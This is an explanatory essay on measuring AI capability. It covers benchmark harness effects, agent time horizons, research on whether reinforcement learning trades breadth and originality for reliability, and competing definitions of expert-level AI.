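GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by more than 20 points under the standard setup, but by 2.5 points with the adapted setups. Comparing Gemini's adapted score with Fable's standard one would put Gemini ahead, although Fable leads by more than 30 points when both use the same software.

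The standard and adapted setups are useful for different purposes, and neither gives a model's true score. The standard setup gives every developer's model the same software, which makes comparisons between companies fairer, and tests whether a model can choose for itself what to write down. Its score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how well a model manages with limited memory. The adapted setup is closer to what customers use, so its score is more useful to a buyer.

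Good software can also make up for a weaker model. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with one graphics card and a nine-hour limit. That is above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though on a different set of games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

### RE-Bench and what replaced it

On RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven AI research tasks, agents outperformed human experts at two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and still ahead at 32. The longer budgets were totals across separate attempts, so the results partly reflected how much each side gained by trying again and keeping its best result.

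People needed time to read the code and plan, but then kept improving. The agents started quickly but gained less from each extra hour. METR notes that agents often write code in one go and look up fewer things, which helps most when time is short. So at that time, an agent's speed could make up for lower quality on a short task but not on a long one.

That result no longer describes the leading models. In METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The old pattern of agents falling behind as tasks get longer has also weakened in OpenAI's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

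| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In March, agents were a little more than half as successful on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones, and by October they were about three-quarters as successful. The kind of work made a larger difference than its length. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

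People still lead on some work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In 2024, whether people or agents did better depended on how much time they had. On METR's newer tasks, it seems to depend more on whether anyone can check the result quickly.

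### Work that has to happen in order

When each step of a job depends on the one before, extra copies can't speed it up, and faster thinking shortens only the time spent thinking. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with six spent on thinking and programming and four on waiting for experiments that have to run one after another. A model that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast cuts the total to 4.6 weeks, making the project 2.2 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would take four weeks.

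OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run several agents at once, write code faster and start more experiments. The company doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks. By contrast, according to Mowshowitz, METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because METR estimated only about a twofold speed-up. In the ten-week example, making the thinking six times as fast would double the project's pace, and even unlimited thinking speed could not raise it beyond 2.5 times the original. A company could therefore double its pace before this kind of limit became obvious. But the share of time spent waiting in the example is invented, and real laboratories can run many experiments at once if they have enough computers.

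When experiments are slow, quality can save time that speed can't. A researcher who chooses experiments well may need two where another would need four, which halves the waiting. ARC-AGI-3 measures something similar, because each action in a game is a small experiment. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median person who finished the level. A system that relied on trying everything quickly would need many more actions, which would matter a great deal if each one took a month in a laboratory.

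### Work that nobody can check

Without a verifier, a user can't turn a hundred attempts into one good result. A hundred proposals for a company's strategy may include an excellent one, but the company might need years to find out which one it was. The models' designs for new AI tests have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a METR staff member had to judge each one.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) objects that verifiability is a matter of degree. He argues that standard training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and that skills models learn on easily checked tasks carry over to other tasks. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check work, and cites progress even on a benchmark of conceptual arguments in philosophy.

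Todd may be right about progress even if extra attempts are no more useful. He argues that later models will be better at this work, which would be a gain in quality. A user who has today's model and no way to check its output can't get the same gain by running more copies.

Better models could also check answers, which would make many attempts useful for a wider range of work. Their value would depend on whether they made different mistakes from the models they checked. A model that checks the work of its own copies is likely to accept the errors they share, and many attempts are also least likely to avoid those errors.

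## Does making a model more reliable cost it breadth and originality?

Extra attempts are useful only if a model's answers differ from one another, and training that makes a model succeed more often can also make its answers more alike. If that is unavoidable, developers have to choose between reliability on one side and breadth and novelty on the other. Benchmark scores may seem to rule this out, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest. But the decathletes' results could hide a conflict between events, and a rise in both abilities from one generation of models to the next can likewise hide a trade-off within each generation. Here are four invented models:

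| | Reliability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Older model 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Newer model 1 | 70 | 90 |
| Newer model 2 | 90 | 70 |

Across all four models, the correlation between reliability and novelty is about 0.72, and both newer models score higher than both older ones on both measures. Within each generation, the correlation is −1. If a developer knows how to build only these models, choosing the more reliable one in either generation means gaining 20 points of reliability and losing 20 points of novelty. A factor analysis of the whole table would find a strong general factor, but that wouldn't help the developer make this choice.

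To detect a trade-off, researchers have to hold resources fixed. They can take one model, train it further, and measure what it gains and loses. Theorists can also ask what any system could achieve with the same information.

### Guessing a language from examples

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models text generation as a game. The game has a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite, and each language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its outputs are strings in the secret language that the adversary has not yet shown.

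The generator receives only valid strings and gets no feedback on whether its own outputs are right. In this game, an output outside the secret language corresponds to a hallucination, a plausible but false statement by a language model.

Suppose the strings are integers. One candidate language contains all of them, and the others are "every number from −1 up", "every number from −2 up", and so on. The adversary has shown 5, −3 and 2. To be sure of avoiding errors, the generator must output only new numbers above −3, which belong to every remaining candidate. Outputting −4 could be an error, because the language might start at −3.

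Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm wins this game for every list of candidate languages. The result is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most interesting lists, no algorithm can reliably identify the adversary's language. Generating valid strings is therefore easier than identifying the language.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the algorithm. In each round, the algorithm keeps only the candidate languages that contain every string shown so far, and arranges some of them in a chain, each inside the one before. It then outputs a string from the innermost language it has reached. After enough rounds, the secret language is in the chain and contains every language further in, so the output is valid.

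The algorithm achieves this by narrowing its output. Early in the game it draws on languages that are too large, and some of its outputs are invalid. Later it may draw on smaller and smaller parts of the right language, a kind of narrowing that machine learning researchers call mode collapse. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether another algorithm could avoid both problems.

### When full coverage and full validity conflict

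Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that in most cases no algorithm can. They say that a generator has breadth if, given enough examples, it becomes able to output every string in the language that it has not yet seen. They proved that a generator can't both have breadth and avoid all invalid outputs if:

1. the list of candidates is one for which no algorithm can identify the secret language from valid examples;
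2. the generator learns from valid examples only;
3. some procedure can determine whether the generator could ever output a given string.

Any generator that writes one token at a time meets the last condition, including language models with or without tools. Kalavasis and colleagues report that later work, some of it by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, largely removed the need for this condition. The condition about the list matters more, because when the list of candidate languages is finite, an algorithm can eventually identify the right one and the conflict disappears.

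The game with whole numbers shows why the conflict arises. Suppose a generator can do both. Its range is the numbers it could output plus those it has been shown. The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The language might be "every number from −1 up", so at some point the generator's range has to be exactly that. The adversary then shows −2 and continues upwards until the range is "every number from −2 up", then shows −3, and so on forever.

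In the end the adversary has shown every whole number, so the secret language contains them all. But the generator's range repeatedly left out infinitely many valid numbers. A generator that included all the numbers from the start would avoid this, but it would produce invalid outputs if the language actually stopped at −1.

Kalavasis and colleagues also considered a slightly weaker goal, which lets the generator leave out any finite number of valid strings. They proved that, under the same conditions, a generator whose range eventually stops changing still can't meet this goal.

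Negative examples remove the trade-off between breadth and validity. If the generator has seen −3 and is told that −4 is invalid, the only language left is "every number from −3 up", and it can safely output everything in that language. Gold showed that with both valid and invalid examples, an algorithm can identify the correct language from any list of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues used this to prove that full breadth and full validity are compatible when negative examples are available. They suggest that human feedback after pretraining provides such examples to language models.

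The theorem is hard to apply to real models because it treats a string as either possible or impossible for a generator. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard language model gives every finite text some probability above zero. In the theorem's terms, such a model has complete breadth and can always hallucinate. The theorem doesn't address how likely the good and bad outputs are, which is what matters in practice.

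### How much of a language a generator can cover

Later work measures breadth as the share of a language's strings that the generator ever outputs. One way to calculate this is to rank the strings by importance and find what fraction of the top thousand, the top million and so on the generator outputs. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the original algorithm's share can fall to zero, but newer algorithms guarantee a share of one half while producing only valid strings in the long run.

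Kleinberg and Wei (2026) explain in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that the limit of one half arises because the adversary and the generator are racing to name strings first, and the adversary can always claim about half. Even a generator that knew the secret language from the start could guarantee no more, so by this measure avoiding invalid outputs does not reduce breadth. The earlier theorem still holds because it requires every string in the language to be within the generator's range at once, not a share of them over time.

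A generator can have good average coverage and still leave gaps. For example, a recipe generator might cover half of all important recipes but hardly any Korean ones. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region of a language. When the strings lie along a line, one generator can achieve the best possible local coverage for every candidate language at once, though for some languages the best possible coverage is zero.

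In two or more dimensions, there may be no best generator. This case is closer to real models, which represent a text as a long list of numbers. A generator with the best guarantee for one possible language may have to do worse if the adversary picked a different one. The designer then has to decide which languages matter most, just as a buyer chooses weights for different abilities.

Accepting more errors does not always increase breadth either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, a generator that makes only finitely many errors covers a vanishing share of the language, and no rate of hallucination would raise that share. These collections are too large to write as a numbered list. For any collection that can be listed this way, a generator can cover half the language.

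### What reinforcement learning does to a model's range

In several experiments, reinforcement learning narrowed the model. The theorems give no reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning provides negative examples when a verifier marks wrong answers as wrong.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

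One possible explanation is luck, since a model that makes many attempts may guess the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems that the models could solve. The base model solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. Programming results are even harder to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

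The researchers also found that base models gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that trained models wrote, and concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use methods it already has. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate a stronger model, did better than the base model at every number of attempts, so further training doesn't always cause the narrowing.

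ProRL, a 2025 project, was more optimistic. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL argued that longer reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that its base model fails even after a very large number of attempts.

Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but it failed on 175 (about 7%) of the 2,563 that the base model solved at least once. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, but not normally more than three times as many losses as gains.

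The results varied by task. These figures are for the first version of ProRL:

| Task | Attempts per question | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Colouring a graph | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On three other tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. So ProRL's claim is right for some tasks, but Yue and colleagues' finding holds on balance. Giving up some breadth for reliability is a good trade for most users, because few people can make a thousand attempts at a question. It is a worse trade for a researcher who has a very hard problem and can check answers with little effort.

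### Training past the point of improvement

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the losses. Developers often let a model try each training problem eight times and reward the correct attempts. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already

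1 − (7/8)^256,

which differs from 1 by about one part in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can't make the model's range any wider. But it does make the model favour whichever correct solution it finds most often, and this habit can crowd out methods that it needs for other problems.

In their experiment, most of the useful learning happened early. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, success on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% when the model had one attempt at each problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% when it had 256. Stopping after the fifth pass would have preserved the wider range of problems the model could solve, with almost no loss of reliability.

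Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. On difficult benchmarks, the trained model had a higher success rate than the base model when each had 256 attempts per problem. Because all eight attempts were wrong, the training could only push the model away from wrong answers. This fits the theoretical result that negative examples help preserve breadth, although the theorem does not cover this kind of training.

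Reinforcement learning can also produce methods that a model has never seen. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this in a small artificial setting where they controlled all the training data. They taught a model to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then asked it to reduce long strings to a single letter, with a limit on how much it could write. On harder problems, applying the rules one by one would exceed the limit.

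Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into steps that had not appeared in its earlier training, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model new methods as well as make it more reliable, at least when the model already knows the parts of those methods.

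The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

### Where answers lose their variety

A model can keep its ability to solve problems and still give less varied answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the training stage where this happens. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from every stage, and collected 16 answers to each question across 15 kinds of task. To measure variety, they used a program that turns text into lists of numbers and calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning.

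Developers often train a model in three stages after pretraining. The model first imitates example answers, then learns to favour the better of two answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version | Imitation | Better of two | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons at length | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
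| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from the imitation stage. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this explains its larger drop. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. However, its developers built it from the Think version as it stood after the imitation stage, so the two are not independent tests.

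Some of this loss of variety is an improvement. If a model gives five different wrong answers to a sum and training removes them, its answers become less varied and more accurate. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a programming benchmark, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so the correct answers had become much more alike.

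The conflict is clearer in fiction. The base model's 16 stories had as much variety as about 7 completely different stories, while the fully trained versions' stories had only as much as about 2.6. But a language model judge picked the fully trained versions' stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. A fully trained version is the better choice for a reader who wants one story, but may not be for an editor who wants 16 different ones.

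### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that a user who finds one model repetitive gains less than one would expect by asking several. They collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

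Some overlaps were word for word. Two Qwen models, both from the same company, wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to weaving.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison with unrelated answers. Two product descriptions for a phone case will share many words even if their ideas differ. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

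The critics also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Even so, 80% of the answers from their own newer set of models mentioned a river. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so it is unknown whether models are more predictable than a group of people given the same request.

Researchers also disagree about whether users can restore variety themselves. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that users can't do it by changing how a model generates its answers. But their main test was to switch off the model's written reasoning, which did not restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed the instructions and found that this reliably made answers more varied. The models could already produce unusual answers, so asking for them could work.

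### How to measure novelty

Variety is a poor measure of novelty, because a model can produce 16 different clichés or repeat one original answer 16 times. Pass@k measures whether a model can find an answer, but not whether that answer is new, because most test problems already have known solutions.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) proposes comparing a large set of AI research ideas with the ideas in published papers. This could show that a model keeps returning to a few themes, even when each idea looks new by itself. The method is better at detecting narrowness than originality, because a set of ideas could match the published ones perfectly and contain nothing new.

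Expert ratings are more direct, but they depend on what the experts can see. In an earlier study, reviewers rated AI research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked whether this advantage lasted once someone carried the ideas out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either a person or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper, which other experts rated without knowing where the idea came from. Ratings are out of 10:

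| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Even the novelty rating of the AI ideas fell by a full point, although the researchers were not allowed to change the core method. A high novelty rating for a written idea is therefore weak evidence that it will lead to a useful new result. The model dates from 2024, so these ratings are little guide to current systems, but the caution about early ratings applies to any model.

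Famous open problems are a much stricter test. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI also released a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

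This result meets both parts of the definition of novelty with little need for subjective judgment. The proof can't have been in the training data, because no proof was known, and the proof checker establishes that it is correct. A system with a proof checker can also be original without its model being reliable, because the checker tests whether a given output is valid. The generator in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game has no access to such a test.

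A proof like this tests only some kinds of originality. People had chosen the problem and knew that it mattered, whereas Si and colleagues' system had to propose its own projects, and AI is weaker at choosing good research questions. Announcements of successes also leave out the problems that a model failed to solve, so the proof shows that an AI system can produce something very new, but not how often it does.

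It is also unclear which stage of training was responsible. The run of solutions that Pachocki described followed a switch to a model with a lower pretraining loss, which suggests that pretraining contributed a lot. That would be compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the base model already has.

### Which losses are avoidable

The theorems rule out complete coverage with no invalid outputs only for systems that learn from valid examples alone. They don't apply when a developer can tell the model which answers are wrong. For every model, though, the probabilities of all possible answers to a request must add up to 1, so a model that tells the same story 90% of the time can tell other stories only 10% of the time. But a model can succeed every time without repeating itself, as a good novelist does, so this limit doesn't force a choice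 between variety and reliability.

Training methods caused most of the losses in the experiments. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training the same base model on the same set of mathematics problems. With one attempt at each Minerva question, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and imitation 36.0%. With 256 attempts, imitation scored 66.9% and reinforcement learning 55.2%. A developer who uses only one of these methods has to choose between reliability and range, but a different method might reduce the trade-off.

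Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found one. They let a base model write each answer, but wherever its preferred next token differed from that of a version trained with reinforcement learning, they used the trained version's choice. This happened at only about 4% of tokens. On 120 competition problems, the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning:

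| | Success with one attempt | Success with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Version trained with reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 18.4% | 67.5% |

The base model alone succeeded 10% of the time with one attempt. Compared with the trained version, the combination loses less than a point of reliability and gains six points of range. It needs more computation to recover that range, because it has to run two models at every step. But it shows that a large gain in reliability doesn't have to bring the full loss of range seen in the trained version.

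The trained model opened nearly every answer with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word produced 35% of the improvement. An opening that makes answers look alike can therefore help a model reason, and most of the text after it can still vary.

Better models are stronger in both abilities, but that doesn't automatically remove the tension between the two. Like the newer pair in the four-model example, the AI systems that have solved open problems are also more reliable than the models of 2024. Yet *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. Greater size alone therefore seems unlikely to solve this problem. Even when such models were asked to brainstorm first or to write several stories at once, their stories were still much less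 varied than those of their base models.

The size of any remaining trade-off in the leading models is unknown. The comparisons between base and trained versions used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their best models. Outsiders can see that each generation does more than the last, but they can't tell whether making it more reliable reduced its breadth or originality.

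## What would show that a model matches human experts?

A model can be more accurate than a doctor on an exam and a hundred times as fast, yet still make mistakes that no doctor would make. One could reasonably say that it matches human experts or that it doesn't, because the phrase "matches human experts" doesn't specify what is being compared, such as accuracy, speed or the kinds of mistakes made.

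### Which expert, which tasks, what budget

Suppose a company tests a legal model against ten lawyers. It could compare the model with the typical lawyer, the best of the ten, or all ten working together. If the lawyers' skill follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so a model that equals the typical lawyer is well behind the best one. Lawyers working together can do better still. If three lawyers each know a random 60% of the answers, and each recognises a right answer when a colleague gives it, together they know about 94%.

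The choice of expert also affects time horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, people's speeds typically differ by a factor of 2.3. If METR had timed people who were faster by that factor, a model with a 27-hour horizon would instead have a horizon of about 12 hours.

The choice of tasks matters because some professional work is hard to test. A lawyer has to notice when a client has left something out, but an exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it. Time and cost matter too. On RE-Bench in 2024, whether agents or people were ahead depended on the time budget. A model that writes a report as good as a lawyer's at twice the cost matches the lawyer's quality but isn't a sensible replacement.

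Because good comparisons are expensive, "human expert level" often means the average performance of a few people who were available. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours of work and cost almost $1 million at $300 an hour.

### Six rules, one model

After choosing the expert, tasks and budget, evaluators still have to decide how to combine the model's scores on different abilities. For example, a hypothetical model might be 50 times as fast as the expert and have 10 times the breadth, but be only 70% as reliable and 60% as original.

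| Rule | Result (expert = 1) |
|---|---|
| Average | 15.3 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the four scores and take the fourth root | 3.8 |
| Harmonic mean: 1 divided by the average of 1/score | 1.2 |
| Average, with any score above 1 counted as 1 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.6 |
| Share of abilities at or above the expert's | 2 out of 4 |

By the geometric mean the model is far above expert level, and by the minimum it is not there yet. The average, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all belong to one family:

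M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p + x₄^p) / 4)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to x₄ are the four scores. The result is their average when p is 1 and their harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. The lower p is, the less a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another.

The geometric mean still lets strength in one ability make up for severe weakness in another. Doubling the model's speed to 100 raises the result from 3.8 to 4.5, exactly as much as doubling its novelty would. If the model's reliability fell to a hundredth of the expert's, its geometric mean would still be 1.3, so a system that almost nobody could use would count as above expert level.

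Counting every score above 1 as 1 changes the result more than the choice of mean does. With that limit, the average is 0.83 and the geometric mean is 0.81. The limit makes sense when extra speed has no use, such as when a report that is ready in a minute won't be read until morning.

The scores also depend on how people measure each ability. If the expert succeeds on 99% of tasks and the model on 69.3%, the model's success rate is 0.7 of the expert's. But it fails about 31 times as often, so an insurer might score its reliability as 1/31, or 0.03. Using failure rates instead of success rates lowers the same model's geometric mean from 3.8 to 1.8 and its minimum from 0.6 to 0.03.

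### Three published definitions

The best-known definitions of advanced AI use different standards. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates performance from generality in defining artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system is "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" from the 90th and "virtuoso" from the 99th. An expert AGI must reach the 90th percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

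This rule counts only how many tasks a system passes, so it gives no extra credit for scoring far above the 90th percentile on one task and no extra penalty for failing badly at another. If "most" means more than half, a system could fail completely at four tasks in ten and still qualify. The percentiles do at least specify which people the system is compared with, which few claims about expert-level AI do.

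*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult instead of an expert. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of how human mental abilities are organised, and weights them equally. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. A system scores 100% if it reaches the adult level on all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

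Each ability can contribute at most 10 points, so the overall score is an average with a limit on each ability. A model with vast knowledge can't score higher on knowledge than a well-educated person, but strength in one area can still offset a total lack of ability in another. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, so its geometric mean and minimum would be zero, while its average is 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend looking at the whole profile, since a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would behave like someone with amnesia.

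Those scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. Even a score of 100% would not show that a model matches experts, because the framework's standard is a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults can't perform surgery or draft a merger agreement. *A Definition of AGI* found GPT-5-era systems narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks, so a system could exceed specialists in several professions while falling short of this standard.

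The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a much stricter standard, "top-expert-dominating AI", which means a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to dominance, so it needs no weights, and the invented model fails it no matter how fast it gets. No human meets the standard either, since nobody is as good as the best chemist, the best barrister and the best poet at all three jobs. A system could transform most office work long before it met this standard.

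| Definition | People compared | How abilities combine |
|---|---|---|
| Expert level in *Levels of AGI* | 90th percentile of skilled adults | most tasks must pass |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult | average of ten, each with a limit |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | the best experts in each field | virtually every task must pass |

### An index that includes people

Besides a definition of the standard, the comparison needs a scale that covers both people and models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published one in September 2026. The lab started from the one-axis Epoch index and added nine tiers of people, from average adults and high-school students to committees of domain experts. It treated each tier as another test-taker with its own benchmark scores.

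The average human cannot be placed on a single axis of ability alongside many AI models, because whoever is higher on that axis should do better on every benchmark. Most people do nearly perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but hardly better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

The lab therefore gave every test-taker four abilities. In simplified form, the expected score on a benchmark is:

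score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

Here a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's abilities, w₁ to w₄ measure how much the benchmark depends on each one, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index. The last term, g, is the expected score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question.

The lab named the four axes after looking at which benchmarks depended on each. "Fluid intelligence" comes mainly from abstract puzzles, "scientific knowledge and reasoning" from science and mathematics questions, "agentic capabilities" from long tasks that a model works through alone, and "legacy QA" from older question-answering tests. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version. One number may summarize models' scores well enough, but it no longer does once people's scores are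 included.

The equation adds the abilities together, so a strong skill can compensate for a weak one within a benchmark. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. These results are a practical reason to add abilities when fitting benchmark scores, but they don't show that a strong skill can compensate for a weak one in real jobs.

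The results differ sharply by axis:

| Axis | Best models, around September 1, 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human tier | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | reaching skilled generalists | past committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | probably above average people, below experts | level with domain experts by spring 2027 |

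The lab made no forecast for the legacy axis, because nobody had run the tests that define it on current models.

Every model since 2023 on the first row's axis is above the human tiers, including models that nobody would have trusted to run an experiment, so the row doesn't show that models are better scientists than committees of scientists. On a set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and domain experts scored 43%. The questions cover all of chemistry, while each expert specializes in one part of it. The lab says the result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

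The other two rows are less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so little data, many arrangements of abilities fit the scores, so the lab had to add assumptions. It required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and it expected each new model in a family to improve on the one before. Without these assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes.

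Even with them, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six, and both placements fit the scores equally well. In those four, models were about to pass every human tier on agentic work but were still below the average person on puzzles. The human tiers for agentic work are based on only a few measurements, so the runs differ mostly in where they place people, and better data on people would do the most to resolve the difference.

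The placement on puzzles may also be out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's software, although different benchmarks define the axis.

### METR's tests against skilled people

Tests in which people and models attempt the same tasks need fewer assumptions. In the update by Kinniment and colleagues, models usually matched or beat people on coding and optimisation tasks. Those people had relevant experience but were not the best in the world. Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates, so many of the longest tasks have no measured human performance to match.

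The comparison also depends on how often the people succeed. A 50% time horizon uses the same success rate for every model, regardless of how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the length of the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR tested. This is the length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one.

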